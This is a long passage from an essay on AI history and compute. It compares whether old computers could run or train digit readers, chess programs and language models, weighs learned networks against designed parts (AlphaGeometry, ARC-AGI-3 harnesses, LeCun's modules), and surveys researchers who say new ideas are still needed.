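A still older computer could probably have trained this network. The network does about 64,000 multiplications and as many additions per picture, and a training step takes about three times that total, or 384,000 FLOP. The 1989 run used 167,693 pictures, counting repeats, which comes to 6.4 × 10¹⁰ FLOP. A PDP-10 would have needed 18 hours at full speed, or about a week at a tenth of that speed. A small team could have collected and labelled seven thousand digits by hand. So for reading digits, McCarthy was right about both running and training. Researchers in 1970 lacked a way to train several layers at once.

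Karpathy's five runs add up to 209 passes, which would have taken 27 days on the 1989 workstation, but he knew from other people's work what to try. Someone without that knowledge would also have had to test the ideas that fail, so the runs don't show that researchers in 1989 could have found the improvements. LeCun (2019) wrote in *Deep Learning Hardware* that the available hardware and software tools had greatly influenced progress in neural networks.

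### Chess with far less calculation

Because players have ratings, chess offers the best test of McCarthy's view of hardware, including his prediction that human-level programs would need far less calculation. In the Elo system, a player rated 200 points above an opponent can expect to score about three-quarters of the points in a match. Kasparov was rated about 2,850 when he lost to Deep Blue in 1997.

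In 2020 an amateur experimenter took Stockfish 8, a strong free chess program from 2016 that searches without a neural network, and had it play slower and slower versions of itself. He concluded that it would match Kasparov on a 100 MHz Intel 486, a desktop processor that was on sale in 1994. His 2021 follow-up, *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)*, gives ratings for different numbers of positions searched per move:

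| Positions per move | Rating |
|---|---|
| 17.5 million | 3,302 |
| 1.1 million | 3,205 |
| 137,000 | 2,977 |
| 68,000 | 2,802 |
| 17,000 | 2,439 |
| 4,300 | 1,903 |

By these figures, Stockfish needs to examine about 83,000 positions per move to reach Kasparov's level. Deep Blue examined 200 million a second, or 36 billion in a three-minute move, which is more than 400,000 times as many. The follow-up compared Stockfish with past desktop programs and estimated that it could have reached Kasparov's level on an ordinary PC of about 1997, whereas the desktop programs of the time only got there around 2006. On these figures, the better program was worth about ten years of faster hardware, while the first version had suggested fifteen.

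The ratings come from different lists of players, so they are not strictly comparable. Running a modern program unchanged on an old processor also wastes some of the processor's speed, and the experimenter thought that adapting the program might make it a few times faster.

His benchmarks suggest that Stockfish examines roughly 20 to 50 positions a second for each MIPS. A 1 MIPS computer would examine 3,600 to 9,000 positions in three minutes, giving it a rating of about 1,800 to 2,250, between a good club player and a weak master. The Novag Super Constellation, a 1984 chess computer with a 4 MHz processor, had a rating of 1,631. If the 1 MIPS computer took half an hour to a little over an hour per move, it could reach Kasparov's level. McCarthy had asked Moravec for a slow demonstration of this kind in 1976. It is doubtful that a PDP-10 could have done this, though, because the 2020 experiment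 gave Stockfish a gigabyte of memory, about 850 times as much as a PDP-10 had.

A program can also play chess well while looking at very few positions. Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained a transformer with 270 million parameters to estimate how likely a move is to win (*Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, 2024). In each position it scores every legal move, usually about 30, and plays the best without looking further ahead. It reached a rating of 2,895 in fast games against people on Lichess, but only 2,299 against other programs. It also made aimless moves in winning positions, so the team let Stockfish choose among its top moves when they all looked certain to win.

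Each evaluation processes 79 tokens, so by the 2N rule one move requires 79 × 2 × 270 million × 30 ≈ 1.3 × 10¹² FLOP. The next table compares this with the figures for the two searching programs. The Deep Blue figure uses Moravec's estimate of 16,000 instructions per position.

| Program | Positions per move | Operations per move |
|---|---|---|
| Deep Blue | 36 billion | 6 × 10¹⁴ |
| Stockfish 8, at Kasparov's level | 83,000 | 2 to 4 × 10⁹ |
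| DeepMind's network | about 30 | 1.3 × 10¹² |

The network looks at almost as few positions as a person does, but it does hundreds of times more arithmetic than Stockfish. A 1 MIPS computer would need about fifteen days to calculate each of the network's moves. Stockfish does the least arithmetic of the three, though the network looks at the fewest positions, which is the usual measure of calculation in chess.

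Better-designed networks can need less arithmetic. Daniel Monroe and the Leela Chess Zero Team adapted the transformer to chess in *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (2024). Ruoss and colleagues acknowledge that networks of this kind beat theirs at similar size with fewer FLOP. BT4, a network from the Leela project, chooses a move in a single pass. In *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (2026), it won all five games against a player rated above 2,100. If its layers have the usual proportions, BT4 has about 190 million parameters and needs about 2.4 × 10¹⁰ FLOP per move. That is about a fiftieth of what DeepMind's network uses, but still more than Stockfish needs to reach Kasparov's level.

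McCarthy was right that far less calculation would be enough, by a factor of 100,000 or more. He expected the saving to come from programs that divided a position into parts as people do, but Stockfish still searches the whole board and saves calculation only by deciding much better than earlier programs which lines to ignore.

People found these savings by experiment. Moravec (1998), in *Power and Presence*, attributed progress in chess to faster machines and "a handful of good ideas, culled by trial and error" from many more. According to the write-up of the chess experiments, Stockfish's developers test a change by playing thousands of fast games, some with only 30 seconds for each side. On a modern processor that examines a million positions a second, a one-minute game takes 60 million positions. A 1 MIPS computer examining 50 a second would need two weeks for the same game, and 38 years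 for a thousand of them. Shorter games would have taken less time, but they would have tuned the program for hasty play.

### Paying for one kind of compute with the other

Developers can reduce the computation needed to run a model by using more in training. One way is to train a small network on far more text than the 20 tokens per parameter that would be best for training alone. Meta trained its Llama 3 models on 15 trillion tokens, or nearly 1,900 per parameter for the smallest model, which has 8 billion parameters. The extra training is worthwhile if enough people use the model.

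The opposite trade is to train less and let the model do more work on each question. Villalobos and Atkinson (2023), of the research group Epoch AI, give the example of instructing a model to reason step by step in *Trading off compute in training and inference*. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* reports that models trained with 10²⁵ FLOP needed about 111,000 tokens to score 70 per cent on GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions. Models trained with a tenth of that FLOP needed 1.6 million tokens, or 14 times as many.

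If a computer can easily check answers, as with a formal proof or a program that must pass tests, the model can make far more attempts, and using a million times the usual compute may still be worthwhile. In other cases, according to Epoch AI, extra compute is usually worthwhile only up to a few factors of ten.

In a year, a 1 MIPS computer can do about 3 × 10¹³ FLOP, a ten-billionth of what GPT-3's training took. Even if running the model for longer could compensate for a thousandfold cut in training compute, the computer would still fall short by a factor of ten million, and it has no compute to spare for the longer runs.

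Distillation, in which a small or fast system learns to imitate a larger or slower one, offers a better trade-off. DeepMind's chess network learned from 15 billion evaluations by Stockfish 16, which took 8,864 days, or about 24 years, on one processor. By the 6ND rule, training the network then took about 5 × 10²¹ FLOP, or 165 million years at 1 MIPS. Ruoss and colleagues point out that the method requires a strong player from the start and that the trained network is unlikely to play much better than its teacher.

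Distillation also explains much of what EXO Labs showed on its Pentium II. Karpathy had trained the two smaller models on TinyStories, a collection of simple stories written by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Meta made Llama 3.2 1B by cutting down a larger Llama model and training the result to imitate larger ones. All three models fit, or nearly fit, on an old computer because developers had first used a great deal of compute to train much larger models.

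### What an old computer was fast enough for

The founders' claim is strongest if it is about running a finished program. A 1970 computer could have run a good digit reader, and could perhaps have played master-level chess. No one has shown that it could run a program with general intelligence, and GPT-3 would have needed a supercomputer of the 1990s. But this doesn't rule out a smaller program, and chess shows that the first program to work may be larger than necessary.

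It is much harder to defend the claim that old computers could have trained a modern model, rather than just run one. They could have trained the digit network, but not a useful language model. Since GPT-3, better methods have reduced the compute needed to reach a given level of performance. If it has kept halving every eight months, as Ho and colleagues found it did up to 2023, matching GPT-3 in 2026 would take about one five-hundredth of the original compute. That is still 20 years on ASCI Red and 19 million years at 1 MIPS. The halving would have to continue for another sixteen years to bring training down to one year at 1 MIPS, and there is no particular reason to expect the trend to last that long.

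Old computers would have been too slow for finding any of these methods by experiment, except possibly the digit reader's. Stockfish's developers tested their changes on fast computers, and dbrll worked from a design that Google researchers had found on modern hardware. A researcher in 1970 who was given the finished program could have run it, but not the thousands of trials that led to it.

The lack of data was just as serious for language. Large libraries held enough text to train GPT-3, but it was on paper. GPT-3's 300 billion training tokens come to about 1.3 × 10¹² characters, so a thousand typists working at 60 words a minute would have needed about 29 years to enter them. The Brown Corpus, the standard computer-readable sample of American English at the time, had about a million words, roughly a 200,000th of the amount used to train GPT-3.

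## One learned network or many designed parts, 2012 to 2026

All the training costs in those comparisons are for uniform learned systems, in which one general network gets its abilities from data through one training procedure. Minsky expected such systems to fall short unless people designed many ways to think and an organiser for them. If he was right, a single trained network should do poorly at certain kinds of thinking, fail to improve at them as developers add data and compute, and improve only when somebody adds a part designed for the purpose. Sutton's bitter lesson predicts that the designed part will help for a few years, until a larger network does as well without it.

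These predictions differ mainly on what happens over time, so a single result seldom shows which is right. Every system also involves some design, since people designed the Transformer and chose its training text. A more useful distinction is whether a designed part contains knowledge about a particular kind of problem. Each of Minsky's ways to think would hold some, whereas a larger memory or a faster search holds none and helps with almost any problem.

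### Design that learning replaced

By the early 2020s researchers were using much the same Transformer for text, pictures, computer code and games. DeepMind's Gato (2022) combined several of these in one network of 1.2 billion parameters. It turned words, patches of pictures, button presses and joint movements into tokens and learned to predict the next one. With the same weights, Gato could play Atari games, caption photographs, hold a conversation and stack blocks with a real robot arm. DeepMind trained it on 604 tasks, and on 450 of them it got more than half an expert's score, which is a modest standard. Gato learned many of its tasks by imitating recordings of specialised programs, so it is better evidence that one network can hold many skills than that a network can discover them.

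Brooks's best example of human design inside a neural network was convolution. In 2020 Alexey Dosovitskiy and his colleagues at Google introduced the Vision Transformer, which does without it. The network cuts a picture into patches of 16 by 16 pixels, treats each patch like a word, and has to learn from examples how the patches relate to one another. When trained only on ImageNet's 1.3 million photographs, it did worse than convolutional networks of similar size. When first trained on about 300 million pictures, it classified 88.55 per cent of ImageNet's test photographs correctly. A large convolutional network first trained on the same pictures got 87.54 per cent and needed about four times as much training compute. Doing without convolution mostly required more data, rather than the extra computation that Brooks had worried about.

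Go programs, which McCarthy had used to show that programs lacked ideas, also came to rely less on designed parts. The version of DeepMind's AlphaGo that beat the champion Lee Sedol in March 2016 had one network to suggest moves and another to judge positions. Its designers trained it partly on games between strong human players and gave it features they had chosen for each point on the board, such as how many stones a move there would capture. AlphaGo Zero, published in October 2017, received only the current and recent positions of the stones. It had one network instead of two and learned entirely by playing against itself. After three days of training, it beat the version that had beaten Lee by 100 games to none.

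AlphaGo Zero still relied heavily on search. Its rating was 5,185 when it looked ahead but only 3,055 when the network chose moves by itself, slightly below the first AlphaGo of 2015. DeepMind had removed nearly all the built-in human knowledge of how to play Go well but kept a general method of looking ahead, which added more than 2,000 points to the rating.

### A network that guesses and a program that checks

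Mathematics has provided the best case for combining a learned part with a designed one. Trieu Trinh and his colleagues at Google DeepMind published AlphaGeometry in January 2024. It solves geometry problems by repeating a short cycle:

1. A symbolic engine deduces everything it can from the given facts, using fixed rules about angles, lengths and ratios that people wrote.
2. If the goal is not among the results, a language model proposes something to add to the diagram, such as a new point.
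3. The engine deduces again from the larger set of facts.

Suppose the sides AB and AC of a triangle are equal, and the task is to prove that the angles at B and C are equal too. The engine can't prove this from that fact alone, so the language model proposes adding D, the midpoint of BC. The engine can then show that triangles ABD and ACD have the same three side lengths, so the angles match. In 1956, Minsky found a proof that doesn't need the extra point while working out by hand what a geometry program might do. He compared the triangle with its own mirror image, which has the same two sides with the same angle between them. If the engine had a rule that allowed this comparison, it would not have needed the language model for this proof, so how much a network has to learn depends on how good the designed part is.

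The engine also produced the training data. It started from random diagrams, deduced what it could, and traced each conclusion back to the points it depended on. Any point that the proof needed but the conclusion did not mention became an example of a useful addition. The language model learned from 100 million of these artificial theorems, about nine million of which needed an added point. Trinh and his colleagues tested the result on 30 problems from past International Mathematical Olympiads:

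| System | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| GPT-4 by itself | 0 |
| The symbolic engine by itself | 14 |
| The engine with hand-written advice on what to add | 18 |
| AlphaGeometry | 25 |
| An average human gold medallist | 25.9 |

Neither half could have done this without the other, and the learned guesses beat the hand-written advice. But a few months later Shiven Sinha and his colleagues weakened the case for the learned half. They combined the engine with an algebraic method that the Chinese mathematician Wu Wenjun developed in the 1970s. The combination used no learning and solved 21 of the 30 problems on a laptop, with a five-minute limit for each. This cut the language model's advantage over the best purely symbolic program from seven problems to four.

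AlphaProof, which DeepMind announced in July 2024, covers other branches of mathematics. It writes proofs in Lean, a programming language whose checker accepts a proof only if every step is valid. A network proposes steps, a search explores combinations of them, and training makes the network more likely to propose steps that led to accepted proofs. To get enough practice material, DeepMind used a language model to translate about a million problems into some 80 million formal statements. For very hard problems, AlphaProof also generated many variants and trained on those.

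At the 2024 Olympiad, AlphaProof solved three of the six problems, including the hardest, which only five contestants solved. A second version of AlphaGeometry solved the geometry problem. Neither program solved the two combinatorics problems. Together they earned 28 points out of 42, one short of a gold medal. People had translated the problems into formal language for AlphaProof. It took up to three days on some of them, whereas contestants have two sessions of four and a half hours.

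These systems did not stay ahead for long. In July 2025 a version of Google's Gemini and an experimental OpenAI model each solved five of that year's six problems in ordinary language, within the contest's time limits and without a formal checker. Sutton's account predicts this sequence. Others still found checkers useful. Harmonic, an American start-up, also solved five problems, with proofs in Lean. DeepMind's AlphaEvolve (2025) uses language models to propose changes to a program and an automatic test to score them. It found a way to multiply two 4 by 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications instead of 49, which had been the best known count since 1969.

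The largest claim for such a pairing still needs independent confirmation. In late November 2026 the newsletter writer thezvi reported in *AI #196* that Anthropic's model Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpoge had proved the Riemann hypothesis, which Byrnes had used in 2025 as an example of an unsolved problem. The Lean proof reportedly ran to 17.4 million lines, too many for anyone to check by reading, before Anthropic used Claude to shorten it to 76,000. If the report is correct, people would still have to confirm that the formal statement expresses the hypothesis, but the checker could handle the rest. A larger network would still need the checker, which is valuable for its guarantee rather than for any skill at mathematics.

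### Who does the organising?

Language models had trouble with exact arithmetic, which an ordinary computer does perfectly. In 2022 Luyu Gao and his colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University had a model write a short program for each school maths problem and let the computer run it. When they replaced the numbers in the problems with much larger ones, the model's accuracy fell from about 66 per cent to about 20 if it worked in words, but only from 72 per cent to about 61 if it wrote programs.

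This result fits Minsky's theory well, since a designed part made up for a specific weakness in the network. But the part was an ordinary program interpreter, and the network itself worked out what to calculate. Developers have since given language models web search, files that serve as memory, and other programs to call. In most of these systems the model decides which tool to use next, so it has learned in training to do the organising that Minsky wanted people to design.

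Some systems also divide work among several agents, each a running model with its own instructions. According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO*, Anthropic reported that its Fable 5.2 model coordinated more than 1,000 subagents for eight days and produced a prototype operating system that starts up on a laptop. This resembles Minsky's society in size, but his agents were supposed to be simple and of very different kinds, while these are presumably copies of one network, or a few similar ones, with different assignments.

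### One model with two scores

ARC-AGI-3, a set of simple video games, gives a clearer measure of how much the software around a model can add. The player sees a 64 by 64 grid of coloured cells and has a few permitted actions, but gets no rules, list of objects or stated goal. Zeng, Wang and colleagues explain the scoring in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*. It compares the number of actions the player takes on each level with the number people needed when they first played the game. A score of 100 per cent means finishing every level at least as efficiently as the human baseline.

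A language model only takes in tokens and produces tokens. To play a game it needs other software that sends it the current grid, carries out the action it chooses, and decides how much of the past to include in the next request. This surrounding software is a harness. ARC Prize, the nonprofit organisation behind the test, used two harnesses for GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI began to release in September 2026. The standard one carries forward only the notes that the model chooses to keep. The Provider Adapter uses OpenAI's own features, which preserve the model's hidden reasoning between requests and compact the record when it gets long. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives scores for each level of reasoning effort, a setting for how much the model reasons before it answers:

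| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | OpenAI's context management |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Both columns describe the same model with the same weights, so the harness accounts for 36 points at maximum effort. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* drew attention to the last row. With reasoning turned off, Astra scored 34 points more in OpenAI's harness than at maximum effort in the standard one. Small differences in the table mean little, because ARC Prize uses a single run rather than an average. This may also explain why low effort scored worse than no reasoning.

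OpenAI's features contain no knowledge about games. They supply a memory of what the model was thinking a moment ago, which human players have anyway, so the gap does not show that Astra lacked one of Minsky's ways to think. The gap also does not measure Astra's improvement over earlier models. Many people compared its 99.9 per cent with the 7.8 per cent of GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model from July, but Sol got that score in the standard harness, so the fair comparison is with Astra's 62.7 per cent there. The Decoder reported that the harness had discarded Sol's reasoning after each action. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes the effect of keeping the reasoning and compacting the record. ARC Prize still thinks that a future human-level system should be able to solve the games in the standard harness.

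Other developers designed harnesses that did more. In Schema, by Zeng and colleagues, the model has to identify the objects in a game, write the rules as a program, test the program against what has happened so far, and plan inside it. This is fairly close to what Minsky wanted, because people decided how the thinking should proceed. Schema scored about 99 per cent on the public games with two Anthropic models, when the best verified score on the test's restricted set was under 8 per cent. The developers reported the 99 per cent figure themselves, and it was helped by rerunning any game that scored below 80 with a stronger model and keeping the better result.

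Within a couple of months Astra was doing much of this without instructions. In its notes it described each game in its own compact shorthand, listing objects, positions, rules and planned moves. When ARC Prize let it run code in another harness, it wrote separate tools for each game. For a maze with guards, it wrote a program to find a path, then one for combat, one for moving patrols, and a fourth that compared its predictions with what it saw. The fourth program did roughly the job of one of Minsky's critics. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who has long argued for combining neural networks with symbols, found this "extraordinarily vindicating". But he added in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (Marcus 2026) that no outsider knew how robust the ability was or how the system worked.

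The success of quite different harnesses also suggests that design details matter less than one might think. ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) gives that model a verified score of 30.16 per cent. NVIDIA (2026) reported 100 per cent for the same model in its own agent system, and Strands Agents, which makes an open-source kit for building agents, reported 99.95. ARC Prize (2026) found that one of the three prize-winning programs in a contest for open-source entries scored best with all its extra machinery turned off.

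By late November, ARC Prize's *Results* listed GPT-6.2 at 100 per cent, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at 99.09 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 at 97.72. The list does not name the harness, but its score for GPT-6 is the one obtained with OpenAI's context management, so these figures are not comparable with 62.7. It also gives 5.81 per cent for an October version of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and 0.42 for Meta's Muse Spark Open, which suggests that a good harness cannot make up for a weak model. The games also have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most situations in life.

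### Did the networks grow parts of their own?

Researchers have also looked inside trained networks for a society of methods that formed without a designer, and have found some specialised parts.

AlexNet was an early example of a network whose parts specialised through training. Its designers split it between two graphics cards that exchanged data only at certain layers. In the first layer, the detectors on one card came to respond mostly to edges of any colour, and those on the other mostly to colour. This happened in every training run, whatever random values the network started from. The designers chose the split between the cards but did not assign the two roles.

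Transformers contain units called attention heads, which select the earlier tokens that matter for the next prediction. In 2022 Catherine Olsson and her colleagues at Anthropic described heads that find an earlier occurrence of the current word and make the network more likely to predict whatever followed it. If a story has mentioned Dr Okafor, these heads raise the probability of "Okafor" the next time "Dr" appears. The heads form in a short period early in training, at about the time the network becomes much better at using earlier text to make predictions. Olsson and her colleagues showed that the heads cause this improvement in small networks, but the evidence for large ones was mostly correlational.

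In 2025 Jack Lindsey and other Anthropic researchers traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. One group of internal signals estimates the size of the sum, another determines that its last digit is 5, and together they give 95. The model also has a circuit that makes it decline questions about people by default. Signals that respond to familiar names switch this circuit off, and if that happens by mistake, the model may invent an answer. The model acquired these separate methods, and something like a critic to choose between responses, through training alone.

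But when the researchers asked Claude how it had added the numbers, it described the method taught in schools, with a carried 1. This supports Minsky's complaint about opacity, since the network had developed two useful methods but could not report on them.

Parts like these are also less separate than Minsky's agents. In another Anthropic study, Wes Gurnee and his colleagues (2025) examined how Claude 3.5 Haiku predicts when to start a new line in text of fixed width, and found that no single unit does the job. Several attention heads each contribute to a running count of the characters. The network stores the count as a position along a curve in a space of several dimensions, and other heads compare it with the width of the line.

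Badr AlKhamissi and his colleagues used a procedure that neuroscientists use to locate the brain's language areas to pick out the units in 18 language models that responded more to sentences than to strings of nonsense words. Switching off about 1 per cent of a model's units, chosen this way, badly damaged its performance on language tests, while switching off the same number at random did little. They also looked for units specialised in reasoning or in understanding other people's minds, and found them in some models but not others. Specialised parts can therefore form without a designer, but they do not reliably cover Minsky's list of different ways to think.

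### LeCun's six modules

Yann LeCun, who doubts that language models can reach human-level intelligence, proposed a plan that lies between Minsky's and Sutton's. In *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022), written when he was Meta's chief AI scientist, he divided a machine into six modules:

- Perception estimates the present state of the world.
- The world model predicts how that state will change, including what different actions would do.
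- The cost module scores predicted states by how undesirable they are. Designers fix part of it, and the rest learns to anticipate future costs.
- The actor looks for the sequence of actions with the lowest predicted cost.
- Short-term memory keeps track of states and their costs.
- The configurator adjusts all the others to suit the task.

In LeCun's design, people would choose the modules and training would supply most of their contents. He wanted a single adjustable world model instead of Minsky's many representations, so that the machine could apply what it learned in one task to others. He also wanted the model to predict in summary terms, since a useful prediction of a windy street does not need the position of every leaf.

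LeCun's group at Meta built some of this in V-JEPA 2, released in June 2025, which combines perception and a world model. It learned from more than a million hours of video by predicting its own summaries of hidden portions. The team then trained a second stage on less than 62 hours of recordings from robot arms to predict the results of actions. Given a picture of the goal, the system predicts the results of many possible sequences of movements, carries out the first step of the best one, and then plans again. Meta reported success rates of 65 to 80 per cent when robots picked up and placed unfamiliar objects in places where the system had not trained. LeCun left Meta at the end of 2025 to found a company to develop these ideas.

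V-JEPA 2 has no configurator, and a person has to supply an image of the goal. LeCun's 2022 paper left open how a configurator could learn to break a complicated task into smaller ones. Minsky's 2004 project also did not produce a working organiser. Language models that choose their own tools come closer to having an organiser, though nobody designed it as a module.

### Where designed parts remain

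Minsky was right that a capable system uses many methods, but mostly wrong about where they would come from. Training produced several of these methods inside networks that people had not designed for any particular task, and it also produced most of the ability to choose among tools. The designed parts that have lasted outside the network tend to be general-purpose, such as memory, search, program interpreters and proof checkers. Parts that contained people's knowledge of a subject have usually been replaced by larger networks.

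Robots are the main exception so far, though perhaps not for long. In November 2026 Anthropic reported that Fable 5.2 had scored 64.9 per cent on RoboDojo, a test with a simulated two-armed robot, against 29.8 for GPT-6 Astra. According to the announcement, quoted in thezvi's *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, Fable also did better than most systems built specifically to control robots. An Anthropic employee predicted that robotics would "fall to the bitter lesson too".

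Laurente-Ticong's *OpenAI Leads a Humanoid Robot Benchmark* describes the results of a harder test that came out later that month. Nine general models controlled a simulated humanoid robot by writing code, while a separate controller kept it balanced. The best, GPT-6.2 Astra, completed 61 of its 100 attempts. All nine could steer the robot through a warehouse, but none got any laundry into a washing machine, and in 90 attempts they put only five dishes in a dishwasher rack. The robot persistently had difficulty grasping objects. When it did put a box on a shelf, it pressed the box between its palms without closing its fingers.

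In another experiment, where real robot arms had to stand three bottles upright, the design of the controls made a large difference. New tools let Astra set the speed of a movement and send several commands at once instead of waiting for another response after each. With these tools, the same model succeeded in all ten attempts instead of five, and the median time fell from 16.6 minutes to four. The experimenters made the tools with Codex, OpenAI's coding system, so a trained network also helped write the designed part.

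## Researchers who say new ideas are still needed, 2024 to 2026

Trained networks now do much of what Minsky expected people to design, but several of the researchers who made such networks work still think an idea is missing. McCarthy said an old computer could run human-level AI. These researchers assume chips that are each about a billion times as fast as a PDP-10, and they say that giving the present method more chips and data will not produce human-level AI.

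The current method has two main stages. Pre-training teaches a network to predict text from the web and other sources. Reinforcement learning, or learning from rewards, then trains it on problems with checkable answers, making the steps that led to right answers more likely.

### Sutskever and the age of research

Ilya Sutskever, who co-wrote the AlexNet paper, became OpenAI's chief scientist and now runs Safe Superintelligence (SSI). In November 2025 the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel published a long interview with him, *Ilya Sutskever*. Sutskever called 2012 to 2020 an age of research and 2020 to 2025 an age of scaling. Companies liked scaling, he said, because it was a low-risk investment: more compute and data reliably gave a better model. But the data for pre-training is finite, and he did not believe that a hundred times the scale would transform everything. The field was therefore "back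 to the age of research again, just with big computers". He thought that current methods would "go some distance and then peter out", and that a system able to learn as well as a person was 5 to 20 years away.

He thinks the models lack generalisation, the ability to apply what they have learned to unfamiliar situations. He described a model that introduced a second bug while fixing the first, then brought back the first when asked to fix the second. Yet the same models do very well on hard tests, and he suspects that companies choose their reinforcement learning tasks with those tests in mind. He compared the models to a student who practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours but will probably have a worse career than one who did nearly as well after a hundred.

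Sutskever accepts that evolution might explain why people generalise better than AI models in sight and movement, but he argues that mathematics and programming are too recent for evolution to have prepared anyone for them. He concludes that people "might have just better machine learning, period". This inference is reasonable but uncertain, because people may do mathematics with much older abilities in spatial reasoning, language and planning.

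Sutskever thinks computers are now large enough to test whether an idea works. In the 1990s people had good ideas but could give only small demonstrations, which convinced nobody. AlexNet used two graphics cards, and no experiment in the 2017 Transformer paper used more than 64, which he estimates equal about two of today's. Patel objected that the Transformer became the standard design because people tested it at larger and larger scales, and asked how SSI would recognise the next such idea among fifty. The objection is a good one, since small experiments hardly show the value of better methods. Sutskever replied that SSI's research computing was closer to its rivals' than their spending suggested, because the rivals use much of their computing to serve customers.

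The founders also could not have run his small experiments. The Transformer paper estimated that its larger model needed 2.3 × 10¹⁹ FLOP to train, which would take about 730,000 years at 1 MIPS. Sutskever had one reservation about present hardware. If human neurons do more computing than people think, he said, "things might be more difficult". Moravec and McCarthy had left the same question open in 1976.

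Eight months later, in July, NVIDIA (2026) announced that it had invested in SSI and would help increase its compute tenfold. It quoted Sutskever as saying that SSI had "research that is worthy of scaling up". This is consistent with his earlier remark to Patel that building the best system takes more compute than proving an idea. Outsiders cannot judge the research. The Decoder's *Nvidia invests in Ilya Sutskever's AI lab* reports only that it concerns "overlooked aspects of how the human brain functions".

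Other investors are betting that AI still needs a new idea. In *What are AI neolabs and why are they betting on safe superintelligence?*, Singh cites The Economist's count of 29 research-first companies, founded over two years, that had raised a total of 23 billion dollars. Fewer than 35 per cent had released a commercial product. Minsky had complained that companies could no longer wait ten years for a project to pay off, but these investors seem willing to wait at least a few years.

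### An old problem about credit

One idea Sutskever discussed goes back to Samuel. In reinforcement learning, a model may take hundreds of thousands of steps before it offers a solution. The program then usually grades the solution and uses that one score to adjust every step. This is Minsky's credit-assignment problem again, and the usual method is close to the crude one of spreading the credit evenly.

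A value function estimates how well a task is going before it is finished. If a model gives up on an approach after a thousand steps, a value function can immediately lower the score of the decision to try it, without waiting for the final answer. Samuel's checkers program corrected its scores for positions in a similar way. Sutskever thinks that value functions will make reinforcement learning more efficient, but that anything you can do with them "you can do without, just more slowly". By his account, then, they save compute but do not supply the missing ability.

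Sutskever suspects that people have a very robust value function and that emotions are part of it. As evidence, he cites a patient who lost all emotion after brain damage and then took hours to decide which socks to wear. The patient sounds like Damasio's Elliot, whose indecision Minsky had attributed to damaged critics. The two explanations are similar, because a critic that detects when an approach is failing is a kind of value function. Sutskever thinks evolution may have hard-coded how emotions influence people's value function.

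### Sutton and learning that never stops

People who believe in scaling usually cite Richard Sutton's essay on the bitter lesson, but Sutton thinks language models are only part of the answer. In September 2025, Patel interviewed him about whether they are a dead end. In Sequoia Capital's 2026 podcast *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, he called them an amazing and unanticipated breakthrough in language, but estimated that language is only "20 percent or a quarter of intelligence". He and Javed, his former student, have founded a company called Oak Lab to work on the rest.

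The first thing missing, in their view, is continual learning. A language model's weights stay fixed after its release, so it can keep notes on a user but cannot form new concepts as it did in training. Sutton thinks this matters because of what he calls the big world hypothesis. The world is vastly more complex than any mind in it, since it contains many other minds, so whatever a system learns beforehand will be a rough approximation. The system must keep correcting that approximation for the part of the world it meets.

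The interviewers objected that some makers of self-driving cars train mostly in simulation. Javed answered that engineers had to keep comparing the simulator with real roads and correcting it, and he wanted the machine to do this itself.

The obstacle is catastrophic forgetting. If a network changes all its weights to fit one new example, it damages what the same weights already held. Companies avoid this by collecting data from thousands of users and making one update from the whole batch, which does not let one person teach a model something in particular. Sutton proposes two remedies:

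- Every weight gets its own step size, which sets how far one example can move it. The network learns the step sizes during training, and most end up tiny, so new learning changes only a few weights.
- The program keeps adding units with new random weights, and ordinary training then finds out which are useful. A normal network starts with random weights and gradually uses up the variety they provide.

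Sutton calls forgetting "totally curable" with the right algorithm. The 2024 *Nature* paper he cites as evidence is mainly about a different problem, which is that networks lose the ability to learn new things. In one experiment, a network learned to distinguish pairs of ImageNet classes, one pair after another, and its accuracy fell from 89 per cent on an early pair to 77 per cent by the 2,000th. Adding new random units largely prevented the decline. A network that can keep learning may still forget, so a cure for forgetting has yet to be shown in a network the size of a language model.

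Sutton also wants systems that learn a model of the world, form their own abstractions and use them to plan. He said the field had no examples of learning a model and then planning with it, though he allowed there might be a counterexample. DeepMind's MuZero is one. In 2019 it learned to play Go, chess and Atari games without being given the rules, by learning a model and searching within it. Javed's narrower claim, that no system plans with abstractions it discovered for itself, is easier to defend, although MuZero learned its own internal description of the game.

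Asked whether all this was too ambitious, Sutton said it was "within reach" and that "our computers are so fast". Of the researchers in this section, he sounds most like McCarthy. But Oak Lab's goal is a model with a trillion parameters that runs on 20 watts, the power of a human brain, and Javed called that impossible with current technology. Sutton argued that if computers double in efficiency every 18 months, they will improve a hundredfold in ten years, so running on 2,000 watts today would be enough. At one byte per parameter, a trillion parameters fill the memory of 13 H100 chips, which draw about 9,000 watts at full power. Newer chips hold more, so his figure is optimistic but not absurd. As with the PDP-10, the limit is memory rather than speed, since those 13 chips could in principle produce thousands of tokens a second.

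### World models, new puzzles and a decade of work

Yann LeCun bases his proposed architecture on the belief that text is the wrong thing to learn from. In September 2026 the French magazine Alliancy quoted him calling language models "not a viable path" to human-level intelligence. He often supports this view by calculating how much data a young child takes in through sight. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, and the two optic nerves together carry roughly two million bytes a second, so the child has seen about 10¹⁴ bytes. That is about as much data as the text used to train the largest language models, which would take a person hundreds of thousands of years to read.

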